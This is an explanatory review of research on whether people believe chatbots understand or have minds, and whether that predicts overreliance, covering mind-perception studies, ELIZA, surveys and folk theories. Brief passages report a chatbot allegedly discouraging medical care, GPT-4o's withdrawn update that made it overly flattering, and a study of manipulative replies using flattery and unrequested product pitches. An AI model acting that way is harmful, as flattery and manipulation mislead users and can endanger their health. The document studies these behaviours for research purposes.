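# Lay beliefs that chatbots understand, and whether they predict overreliance

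## What does it mean to believe that a chatbot understands, and to rely on it too much?

Overreliance on AI means accepting wrong output from an AI system. Researchers studied the problem in other automated systems long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and they usually explained it by habit, limited attention or misplaced trust in machines. Chatbots reply in fluent prose to questions on almost any subject, and many users describe them as knowing, reasoning or understanding. A common worry is that people who think this way stop checking the answers, which would be another possible explanation for overreliance.

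A July 2026 lawsuit illustrates the worry. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI over medical advice he received from ChatGPT in 2025. According to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report, Winters had recurrent dizzy spells, and ChatGPT recommended that he limit his movement and stay home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it replied that this was probably nothing dangerous. The next day he was in the hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs caused by blood clots, which his doctors thought his lack of movement had likely brought on. Early replies had advised him to see a professional, but he alleges that later ones did not. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release by his lawyers, Winters says that ChatGPT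 manipulated his language and beliefs "because it knew I was a pastor". These are a plaintiff's allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that treating chatbots as the full explanation for a medical decision oversimplifies it.

The worry rests on the hypothesis that believing a chatbot understands makes a person trust it more, that this trust leads the person to accept its answers without checking them, and that some of those answers are wrong and do harm.

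Each link could fail separately. Belief leads to trust only if people who credit a chatbot with more understanding also trust it more, and if changing the belief changes the trust. The two might instead vary independently, since someone could think that a chatbot has feelings and still doubt its arithmetic. Trust leads to unchecked acceptance only if trusting people verify less and accept more wrong answers. But wary people might accept the answers anyway because checking takes time, and trusting people might check out of habit. Acceptance leads to harm only where the error matters and nobody catches it in time. One example from outside the lawsuits is a case that doctors reported in August 2025. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT before changing his diet took sodium bromide for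 three months and arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations.

Cases like these show that people relied on a chatbot too much, but not whether they did so because they believed it understood them. Nobody measured what Winters believed about ChatGPT before he followed its advice. He used GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew that model's April 2025 update because it made the chatbot overly agreeable and flattering. Flattery, religious language and missing warnings might each have influenced him, whether or not he thought ChatGPT understood him.

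### What people may mean by "it understands"

A person who says that a chatbot understands may mean that it has a working knowledge of a subject, such as blood clots, and can reason from that knowledge. They may mean only that it understands what they are asking. Or they may mean that it understands them as a person, with a particular history, temperament and set of commitments.

People can easily mistake evidence of one kind of understanding for evidence of another. The chatbot's reply about the tenderness in Winters's groin was on the topic he had raised, so in an everyday sense it had understood the request, but if his account is right, the reply was wrong about the medicine. Another reply, "Even this is under God's watch", suited him but had no bearing on the diagnosis. Only the belief that a chatbot understands the subject gives someone a direct reason to accept a factual answer. The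 belief that it understands the request is a reason to think the answer is relevant, but a relevant answer can still be wrong. The belief that it understands the person should matter most for advice that depends on who is asking, such as whether to leave a job. A survey with only a general question about whether ChatGPT "understands" will mix these beliefs together.

People can rely too much on a chatbot whether or not their beliefs about its understanding are correct. A chatbot might understand medicine in some defensible sense and still get a case wrong, as doctors do, and a patient who accepts the wrong answer has overrelied on it.

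### Mind perception

Psychologists use the term mind perception for judging that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. The standard account of its structure comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The researchers collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers averaged each character's ratings on 18 capacities and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings.

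The researchers found two dimensions, which they named Experience and Agency. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience. The dimensions also correlated with different moral judgments. Respondents thought characters with more Agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82), and they found it more painful to harm characters with more Experience (0.85).

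Attributed intelligence is the degree to which a person credits a chatbot with capacities such as knowing, reasoning, remembering and planning. Attributed experience is the degree to which a person credits it with feelings, sensations and similar states. These correspond roughly to Agency and Experience in the 2007 survey. However, Agency in that survey included morality and self-control, which have little to do with whether an answer is correct, and did not include "knowing". Two studies that both report "agency" scores may have measured different things.

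The factor analysis also has limits. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance and Agency for 8%, so most capacities rose and fell together across the 13 characters. The analysis also compared the characters' average ratings. It describes how the typical respondent distinguishes a frog from God, but two users of the same chatbot may not differ from each other on the same two dimensions. The distinction is worth keeping for chatbots mainly because people tend to attribute low to middling agency and almost no experience to AI systems.

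Some beliefs about chatbots have little to do with minds. A folk theory is an informal explanation that people use to make sense of how a technology works. Someone whose folk theory is that the chatbot looks up every answer in a vetted database believes it has little or no understanding, and might accept its answers more readily because of that theory.

### Anthropomorphism and humanlike design

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. Humanlike design means giving a system features that make it resemble a person, such as a name, a warm tone or emojis. Such features can lead people to anthropomorphize the system, but either the design or the anthropomorphism can change without the other.

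In an experiment reported in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, Lee and Hahn (2024) built a humanlike chatbot named Allen. It had a human picture, used first-person pronouns, said hello and goodbye, varied its phrasing, and showed a typing indicator for one to six seconds before each message. All 137 participants in the analysis described a stressful event to this humanlike Allen, then rated, from 1 to 7, statements such as that Allen could think by itself or had the capacity to feel pain. The average was 2.9, below the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Many people were therefore unconvinced that a chatbot with most of the usual humanlike features had a mind, and people who saw the same features disagreed a good deal. Lee and Hahn combined the four statements, which covered both thinking and feeling, into one score, so it is unclear how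 far the disagreement concerned intelligence or experience.

To study design, researchers vary a chatbot's features and measure how people react. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026), for example, varies a package of humanlike cues and measures participants' sense of social presence, the feeling that another responsive entity is there. That feeling is different from a considered belief that the system has a mind.

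### Where the worry came from

The worry that people will believe a chatbot understands them is older than the word "chatbot". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA in the early 1960s. It scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence to a template and rearranged the pieces (Weizenbaum, 1966). A sentence beginning "I am" could come back as "How long have you been" followed by the rest of the sentence. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum noted that this assumption preserves the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood", and that the speaker defends that impression by crediting the partner with background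 knowledge, insight and reasoning ability.

Weizenbaum later told a story about his secretary, which Berry and Ciston (2024) have traced through his writings. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was writing that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The anecdote is weak evidence for that claim, because a person can want privacy from her boss while typing about personal matters without having any delusion about the computer. Later writers nevertheless used the term "Eliza effect" for the tendency to read more understanding into a program's output than the program warrants.

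Weizenbaum was already interested in how believing that a machine understands might lead people to accept its output. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that he built ELIZA to study how people interpret and misinterpret machines, not to invent a chatbot. Four years before the ELIZA paper, he had published a short article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", on a program that played the board game gomoku. *How ELIZA’s Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility*, a repost of Shrager's text, quotes a 1966 passage in which Weizenbaum called for research into the credibility of machine output because people were increasingly making important decisions in response to it. He thought that the illusion that a machine understands might also create the illusion that it has "judgment deserving of credibility".

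In the 1990s, experiments by Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford led to the idea that computers are social actors, meaning that people apply social rules to machines without believing that the machines are persons. In the best-known experiment, published in 1994, a computer presented people with facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants who rated the computer's performance on that same machine gave it 5.6 on average, against 4.5 among those who rated it on an identical machine in another room, much as people are kinder when they evaluate a teacher face to face. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied being polite to the computer. Nass and Moon reviewed this work in 2000 and concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain the results.

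The politeness result did not replicate with desktop computers, the machines used in the original study. That study compared about 20 people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 and got an average of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people get used to it, though participants used to networked devices may also have assumed that the computer in the next room was connected to the first. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) still predicts that the social-actors idea will apply to chatbots, which are newer and have richer social cues than a desktop computer. That prediction is reasonable, and a replication with desktop computers cannot confirm or refute it. Thanking a chatbot is poor evidence that a person thinks it has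 a mind, so a study of belief has to ask people what they believe.

### Reliance, overreliance and underreliance

Reliance is acting on or agreeing with a system's output, whether right or wrong. Overreliance is accepting the output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish these behaviors from trust, which is a psychological state, and point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore no substitute for recording what they do with its answers.

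Definitions of overreliance differ on borderline cases. Ibrahim and colleagues also count delegating a task to a system that should not have it. Some researchers count a case as overreliance only if the person would have chosen better alone. Under the definition above, someone who never checks anything but happens to receive only correct answers has not overrelied, although they took a risk.

To observe overreliance, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many plant the errors themselves. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip with a chatbot. They inserted plausible misinformation into the chatbot's replies and looked for it in the work participants handed in. Some participants hesitated, asked the chatbot follow-up questions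 and adopted the false claim anyway, so people can do something that feels like checking and still overrely. The setting probably encouraged acceptance, because participants were told to use the chatbot and the time limits made the tasks hard to finish without it.

Many studies report a simpler figure, the agreement rate, which is how often the person's final answer matches the system's. This counts people as relying on the system even if they would have given the same answer anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the usual remedy, the switch fraction, for which people first answer on their own and researchers count how often they change that answer to the AI's. Numerical tasks allow a finer version, called weight of advice, which measures how far people move toward the AI's estimate. Someone who first guesses 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, so the weight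 is 0.5.

The other defect is worse for the present question, because the agreement rate counts right and wrong answers together. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ana accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, or 72 right and 10 wrong. Ben accepts 82% of both, or about 66 right and 16 wrong. Both agree with the AI 82 times, even though Ben accepts about six more wrong answers than Ana and rejects about six more right ones.

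### More accepting, or worse at telling right from wrong?

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates two ways in which people like Ana and Ben can differ. Let H be the share of right answers a person accepts and F the share of wrong answers. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is

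d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The criterion, which captures how readily the person accepts anything at all, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Someone with a lower criterion accepts answers more readily. Ana's sensitivity is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. Ben's is 0, because he accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

Believing that the chatbot understands could change either quantity. It could make Ana more willing to accept whatever the chatbot says, while she stays as good at spotting errors as before. Or it could leave her general willingness unchanged but make her worse at spotting errors, perhaps because she stops reading closely. The last two rows of the table illustrate these possibilities with invented but plausible shifts.

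| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Agreements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72 | 10 | 82 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Ben | 65.6 | 16.4 | 82 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Ana, more accepting | 77.0 | 13.8 | 90.8 | 1.28 | −1.14 |
| Ana, less discerning | 65.1 | 13.0 | 78.1 | 0.50 | −0.64 |

Both changes raise the number of errors she accepts from 10 to 13 or 14, but her agreement with the AI rises by nine in one case and falls by four in the other. A researcher who tracked only agreement would report more reliance in the first case and less in the second.

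If all mistakes are equally bad, the more accepting Ana comes out slightly ahead, because she accepts four more wrong answers but also five more right ones. Some leniency is sensible with an AI that is usually right. But it can leave her worse off when accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a blood clot. Losing sensitivity brings no such benefit in this example, because the less discerning Ana accepts more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

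People infer where a system will succeed from what it has already got right or wrong, a process called the human generalization function. This is one way that believing a chatbot understands can make people less sensitive to its mistakes. Someone who has watched a chatbot explain a difficult theorem, and concludes that it understands mathematics, may accept a mistake in simple arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to apply what they learned from a model's successes and failures in one domain to another.

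Both measures require each person to see a fair number of wrong answers, and d′ is undefined for someone who accepts every error or none, unless the researcher applies a correction. The measures also work only when people clearly accept or reject an answer. In a long conversation, people keep one sentence of a reply, drop the next and rephrase a third, and Ibrahim and colleagues stress that much of ordinary chatbot use is like this.

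### Predicting overreliance and causing it

A belief predicts overreliance if people who hold it more strongly accept more wrong answers. To test this, a researcher measures the belief, preferably beforehand, and counts the wrong answers each person accepts. A correlation between the two has several possible explanations. People who know little about medicine may be more likely to believe that a chatbot understands it and also less able to spot its mistakes, in which case their lack of knowledge would explain both. Reliance may also lead to the belief, if people who have relied on a chatbot for months without noticing a problem conclude that it must understand.

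Lee and Hahn's participants who saw more of a mind in Allen rated its messages as more helpful. Perceiving a mind may have made the messages work better, or liking the messages may have led people to see more of a mind in Allen. Lee and Hahn measured mind perception instead of manipulating it because they thought too many things influence it for an experimenter to control it well. They also asked for opinions of supportive messages, and did not test whether participants accepted wrong answers.

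That difficulty hinders any causal test. A belief causes overreliance if changing the belief, and nothing else that matters, changes how many wrong answers people accept. Researchers cannot assign beliefs at random, but they can assign a warm tone, a human name or a paragraph about how language models work, and then check whether the belief changed. If people accept more wrong answers from a friendlier chatbot, the design caused the increase, but the friendliness may have worked through liking or politeness without changing beliefs about the chatbot's mind. A cleaner test keeps the answers identical and varies only what people learn about the system beforehand, though even a description meant to change beliefs about understanding may also change beliefs about accuracy.

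A belief that merely predicts overreliance is enough for some purposes, such as helping a clinic decide which patients to warn about chatbot advice. But teaching people that chatbots do not understand will reduce overreliance only if the belief helps cause it. If the belief is just a marker of something else, people could change their minds and still accept the same wrong answers.

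## What do people think chatbots are, and how do they think they work?

Someone who uses a chatbot may have an opinion about whether it thinks or feels, and also an idea, often a vague one, of how it produces a reply. Psychologists have mostly asked people to rate a chatbot's mental capacities, while interviewers and pollsters have asked people to explain how the system works or to pick an explanation from a list.

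Most Americans now know enough about chatbots to have some opinion. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 87% had heard at least a little about AI chatbots, up from 72% in August 2024. Asked for the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. But 51% of the adults surveyed did not use chatbots, so many of the opinions in a national poll about what chatbots are like come from people with little experience of them.

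### How many people think a chatbot has a mind?

Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, took one of the first measurements of these beliefs after ChatGPT appeared. They asked 300 US residents about phenomenal consciousness, the capacity for subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations, and 67% credited ChatGPT with some possibility of having it. That figure includes people who thought there was a slight chance that ChatGPT felt something, along with any who were sure of it, and none of them had to think its experiences resembled a human's. The news coverage was less cautious. In *Is AI conscious?*, the University of Waterloo answered "Most people say yes", and in *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, Live Science reported a belief in "conscious experiences just like humans".

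The results differ when people rate ChatGPT alongside other characters. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, collected ratings from 529 people and found two factors, Thinking and Experience, similar to the Agency and Experience factors in the 2007 survey. People rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on Thinking, but not above adults. They rated it below everything except robots on Experience. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* (2025) found a similar pattern among people who had watched short videos about language models. They most readily attributed capacities of the mind to the models, then those of the heart (roughly, emotions), then those of the body.

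These results fit the older research on robots and other AI systems, which *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarizes as showing that people attribute moderate agency but little experience to them. Still, *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (Jacobs, 2025), a thesis reporting eleven experiments, found that people often attributed both agency and experience to AI systems. People therefore attribute intelligence more often, and usually more strongly, than experience. Their answers about experience also depend more on how researchers ask.

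In the largest of the recent studies, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,100 people in ten countries: 200 in the United States and 100 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria and South Korea. Each person chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes. The researchers told participants that they were talking to a chatbot, and instructed the model not to pretend to be human or ascribe human characteristics to itself.

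Participants then rated the chatbot on several five-point scales, such as one from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike". The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as anthropomorphizing. By that standard, 90% found the chatbot intelligent, 78% empathetic, 75% conscious and 68% humanlike. These figures are higher than Colombatto and Fleming's even though the threshold was stricter, since a 3 did not count.

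Average ratings on the humanlike scale differed a good deal between countries, at 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Japan's place in the lower group fits poorly with the common idea that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects make people there more open to humanlike machines. However, a national percentage from a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points, and people in different countries use rating scales differently, which may explain part of the gap. Ratings rose with age until the late forties, going by the published coefficients, and then fell. Men and women did not differ significantly.

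### When nobody suggests the word "conscious"

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked participants to describe in their own words whether anything specific had made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human. Three of the researchers read a subset of the answers, listed the aspects people mentioned, and added ten from the academic literature. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for each aspect in all 1,100 answers. The results differ widely for the qualities that appear in both parts of the study.

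| Quality | Rated the chatbot 4 or 5 out of 5 | Mentioned the quality in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | under 0.5% |

People mostly mentioned the conversation itself. The flow of the exchange came up in 32.1% of answers, the chatbot's grasp of the user's perspective in 24.4%, its speed in 22.5% and its authenticity in 18.4%.

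The ratings in both columns probably overstate the share of people who believe that the chatbot is conscious. Some respondents may never have considered the matter before seeing the word on a scale, and after a pleasant chat they may mark every favorable quality on the list. "Conscious" is also ambiguous. Someone who means that the chatbot was alert and kept track of the conversation can give it a 5 without thinking that it has feelings.

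The written answers probably understate belief in the chatbot's consciousness, because the question was about what made the chatbot seem human or not. A participant convinced that it was conscious might still have written about its speed. Even intelligence was brought up by fewer than one in ten people, although nine in ten rated the chatbot highly for it. But the gap is much larger for consciousness, with fewer than one mention for every 150 people who rated the chatbot conscious, compared with about one in ten for intelligence. People seem to accept that a chatbot is conscious if a researcher raises the idea, but rarely to think of it by themselves.

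The 24.4% includes anyone who wrote that the chatbot had failed to see their point of view, because the researchers counted an aspect whether people praised it or complained about it. The figure shows that being understood matters to many people when they judge how human a chatbot seems, but not that a quarter of them felt understood.

Researchers can therefore get a high or a low figure from the same population without anyone changing their mind. The figure rises if they count everyone who allows some possibility of consciousness, or if they ask people to rate a chatbot's consciousness on a scale. Asking people to rate babies and animals as well tends to lower the rating for feelings, since few people would rate a chatbot's feelings above a dog's. If researchers wait for people to raise the subject themselves, the figure is close to zero. Comparing percentages from different methods cannot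 show a trend. Better evidence of a trend comes from a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, cited in Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). It examined the metaphors that people in nationally representative samples use for AI and found that people increasingly see AI as humanlike.

Some people say explicitly that AI knows or understands them personally. Imagining the Digital Future's *From the 2026 survey* reproduces written answers from people asked whether they considered AI a friend. One wrote that AI "has learned me" and is "completely aware of who I am". Another called it a friend "because it understands me", and mentioned its help with e-mails and job applications as well as its kind words. This answer does not distinguish understanding a request from understanding a person. Answering the question was optional, so these responses illustrate the belief but do not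 show how common it is.

### Why fluent text suggests a mind

*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) offers two explanations of why people see minds in chatbots. One, called hyperactive agency detection, comes from research on religion. For an ancestor who heard a rustle in the grass, wrongly suspecting a lion was much less dangerous than wrongly blaming the wind, so evolution may have favored people who detected other agents too readily.

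Reinecke and colleagues illustrate this idea with a virtual-reality experiment by Andersen and colleagues. Andersen's team told participants that they had either a 5% or a 95% chance of meeting another being in a simulated forest, then had them walk through it and look for one. The forest was always empty. Participants thought they detected more beings in mist than in clear air, but their expectations had a larger effect.

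Reinecke and colleagues compare the present confusion over what AI systems are to mist in a forest, and suggest that people who expect a mind in a chatbot are more likely to find one. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine told the model he assumed it would like "more people at Google to know that you're sentient", and asked whether that was true. Such a question can produce its own evidence, because the model replies in keeping with the premise and the user takes the reply as confirmation. The forest comparison doesn't capture this, because an empty forest gives everyone the same lack of evidence, whatever they expect.

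The other explanation is language. Until recently, only people could hold a conversation, so treating conversation as a sign of a mind was almost never a mistake. The habit starts early. In one experiment that Reinecke and colleagues review, infants aged 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which replied in varied beeps. When the box later turned to one side, the infants looked the same way, as they would with a person but not with an ordinary object.

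Chatbots' use of language explains the survey results better than a tendency to sense an agent behind ambiguous sounds, such as a rustle in the grass. A chatbot's text is on topic and responds to what the user has just said. Conversation is also a more direct sign of thinking than of feeling, which fits the higher ratings for intelligence. However, neither line of research tested chatbots, and infants who look where a box turns may not think it has much of a mind.

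The content of a chatbot's replies affects whether people think it is conscious, as does their fluency. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, an earlier survey found that people's judgments of whether a language model was conscious depended less on how knowledgeable it seemed than on whether it reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such self-reflection. Developers who add such a phrase to make users more careful could therefore also make the chatbot seem more conscious. But in the earlier survey, the same cue raised some respondents' ratings and lowered others'. One reader might find an emotional reply sincere, while another might see it as obvious imitation.

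### Does using a chatbot make it seem more like a mind?

Soon after ChatGPT's release, the psychologists Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone found that a short encounter with it led people to see more of a mind in it (*Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT*, 2023). The effect depended on how prone a person was to anthropomorphize in general. They returned to exposure and individual differences in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (2026). A Psychology Today article about that research suggests that familiarity may make chatbots seem "less like tools and more like social actors", at least in some contexts.

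Colombatto and Fleming found that people who were more familiar with AI systems attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. Familiarity may not be the cause, since people who already find a chatbot mindlike may use it more, and an experiment on exposure would test this better than a survey. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in anthropomorphism between heavier and lighter users of AI.

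These results may be compatible. All participants in the ten-country study, including those who had never used a chatbot before, spent four minutes with one just before giving their ratings. If most of the change happens in the first few minutes, further months of use might add little. Part of what the early experiment measured may also have been surprise, since many people in early 2023 were seeing a fluent chatbot for the first time. These results don't settle what years of daily use do.

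Exposure to chatbots may also change the standard people judge them by. *Large language models have divergent effects* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) reports that anthropomorphizing language models strengthened people's perception of their own minds but made the human mind seem less unique. Someone who rates a chatbot as more intelligent after using it may have raised their opinion of the chatbot, or may have decided that intelligence requires less than they thought.

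In the thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, lonelier people attributed more experience to language models, but not more agency. How much more experience they attributed depended on their prior exposure. This result suggests that attributed intelligence and attributed experience vary separately among users of one chatbot, which the 2007 survey left open. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) also treat the two as distinct in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*.

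### Magic, a super searcher or a parrot

Some of the evidence about how people think chatbots work comes from research on privacy. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023 about what they disclosed to it, and asked them to explain or draw how it produced a response. Nearly all the explanations fell into three groups.

Four people had what the researchers called the "magic" model. They pictured a message going in and an answer coming out, with little idea of what happened in between. One described the process as "some kinds of magic I don't know", and another said she had never thought about it. This is barely a theory, but it may be common among people who use a chatbot every day and have no need to explain how it works.

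Eight participants thought of ChatGPT as a "super searcher" that breaks a question into keywords, looks for them on the internet or in a database, and combines what it finds into a reply. Of these, one expected it to use hand-written rules to match keywords to databases, one thought that humans helped generate the responses, and one believed that it also drew on other users' conversations.

The other six held the "stochastic parrot" theory, in which a single trained model produces the reply word by word, using probabilities that depend on the words before. The phrase comes from a 2021 critique by Bender and colleagues, who argued that language models string words together without reference to their meaning. This theory was the most accurate of the three, and everyone who held it had a technical background. The sample was far too small to show how common each theory was in 2023, but it suggests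 that people seldom learned that ChatGPT predicts words just by using it.

Participants also disagreed about whether the system learned from them. Eight thought it used their messages only to judge the quality of its answers, and ten thought the messages could become training data. Two of the ten believed this training produced a personal version of the model. One had noticed that answers improved during a conversation and inferred that ChatGPT was adapting to her. The other hesitated to share her account in case someone else's messages spoiled it. The respondent in 2026 who wrote that AI "has learned me" may have had a similar theory, which is partly about the system's memory and not just about whether it has a mind.

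Later studies found that people still thought of chatbots as super searchers. Lin cites 2025 research in which users confused generating an answer with searching for one. Lin also cites Li, Kim and Lou (2026), who found in focus groups that laypeople's folk theories influence the strategies they use with a chatbot.

A folk theory also affects how people interpret a strange answer. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Participants with a background in computer science, or a lot of experience with language models, treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices were more likely to think the model had done it of its own accord, which they found uncanny and sometimes frightening. They had no theory of how a machine could fail in that way, so they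 explained the nonsense as the work of a mind.

### What people choose from a list

The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research put the question to a national sample of 2,301 US adults in August 2025. They published the data, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) gives an analysis of the answers. Respondents chose what an AI is doing when it replies to a prompt:

| Answer | Share of adults |
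|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

The 28% who chose word prediction is within the margin of error (3.2 points) of the 25% expected if people had guessed randomly among the four answers. But people were not guessing at random, since 45% chose the database, the answer that long experience with search engines and encyclopedias would suggest. The 6% who chose a human writer deserve less attention, because some respondents to any online poll click carelessly, and 5% in this one said that the main thing chatbots do is play video games.

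Regular users did no better than other people: 27% of them chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. Regular users, college graduates and younger people did do better than others on a separate question about how AI learns to write. Overall, 39% knew that it learns from huge amounts of text, 33% thought that programmers had written rules for it, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. A regular user could get the question about learning right and the question about answering wrong, because someone who knows that an AI has "read" a vast number of books and websites may suppose that it keeps them and looks things up in them.

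The poll also included a question about what it means for an AI to hallucinate, and 51% knew that the word refers to making things up. Another 21% took it literally, as the AI creating images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant becoming overwhelmed by too many questions. The question tests whether people know a piece of jargon, so *How do people think AI works?* goes too far in treating the result as evidence that half the public does not know that AI can invent information. Someone who has caught ChatGPT inventing a restaurant knows about the problem but may never have heard the term.

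### Is the database answer wrong?

During training, a language model's weights, a very large set of numbers, are adjusted to predict the next piece of text. When a user asks something, the model computes probabilities for what should come next and produces the reply piece by piece. It does not keep a table of answers, so people who think it looks up replies in a database are wrong.

Many chatbots, however, are more than a language model. They may also search the web or a set of documents and add the results to the text that the model works from. In one test that Lin cites, adding search results improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by between 33% and 49%. A person who believes that a chatbot looks things up is therefore partly right about some answers and wrong about others, and may not notice which are which. After a search, the model still writes the reply and can misreport the results.

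The answer the pollsters counted as correct has a weakness too. Lin lists "just autocomplete" among six partly true misconceptions about language models, because people who say it treat a true statement about training as a complete account of the finished system.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out, according to Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete or parrots | Training does teach them to predict the next piece of text | Further training, search and other tools change what the product can do |
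| They give the average of the internet | They learn patterns from an enormous amount of text | Bland answers mostly come from settings and product choices |
| They just memorize their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most replies recombine patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about the user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during ordinary use | The product may store past chats or a profile and add them to later prompts |
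| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the same weights that encode knowledge and skills |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing at all | They perform many tasks well without a humanlike mind | Being good at a task is different from having beliefs, desires or feelings |

Lin drew these beliefs from academic, public and institutional debate, including publishers' rules on the use of AI, and did not measure how many people hold each one. Several are more likely to come from journal editors than from casual chatbot users. The list is most useful where it pairs opposite mistakes. In the last row, for example, Lin rejects both the belief that a chatbot has a humanlike mind and the belief that it understands nothing, since current models can use information appropriately across many tasks. A person who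 says that a chatbot "understands" chemistry may mean only that it can use information about chemistry appropriately, which agrees with Lin's view.

Polls that ask how chatbots work are therefore harder to score. A respondent who chooses "guessing which words should come next" may understand well how the system works, or may have picked up a dismissive slogan and concluded that chatbots can do very little.

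### Beliefs about minds and beliefs about workings can come apart

Interviews suggest that some people who know how a chatbot works still think it has a mind, and that some people trust a chatbot for reasons other than seeing a mind in it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people, most of them young, pairs of chatbot replies to the same message. One reply in each pair contained a manipulative feature, such as heavy flattery or unrequested product recommendations, and the researchers did not say so in advance.

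When participants in Shi and colleagues' study explained what they had read, some treated the chatbot as an agent trying to persuade them. Others insisted that it was merely predicting text and had no intentions. A third group agreed that it had no inner states but still described its replies in terms of care, desire or disappointment. Shi and colleagues do not report how many people took each view, but the third group shows that people can give a correct account of how a chatbot works and still talk about it as if it had a mind.

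*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that people regularly ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents, even though they said the agents had none. They did so most reliably when the system used language and responded to their actions.

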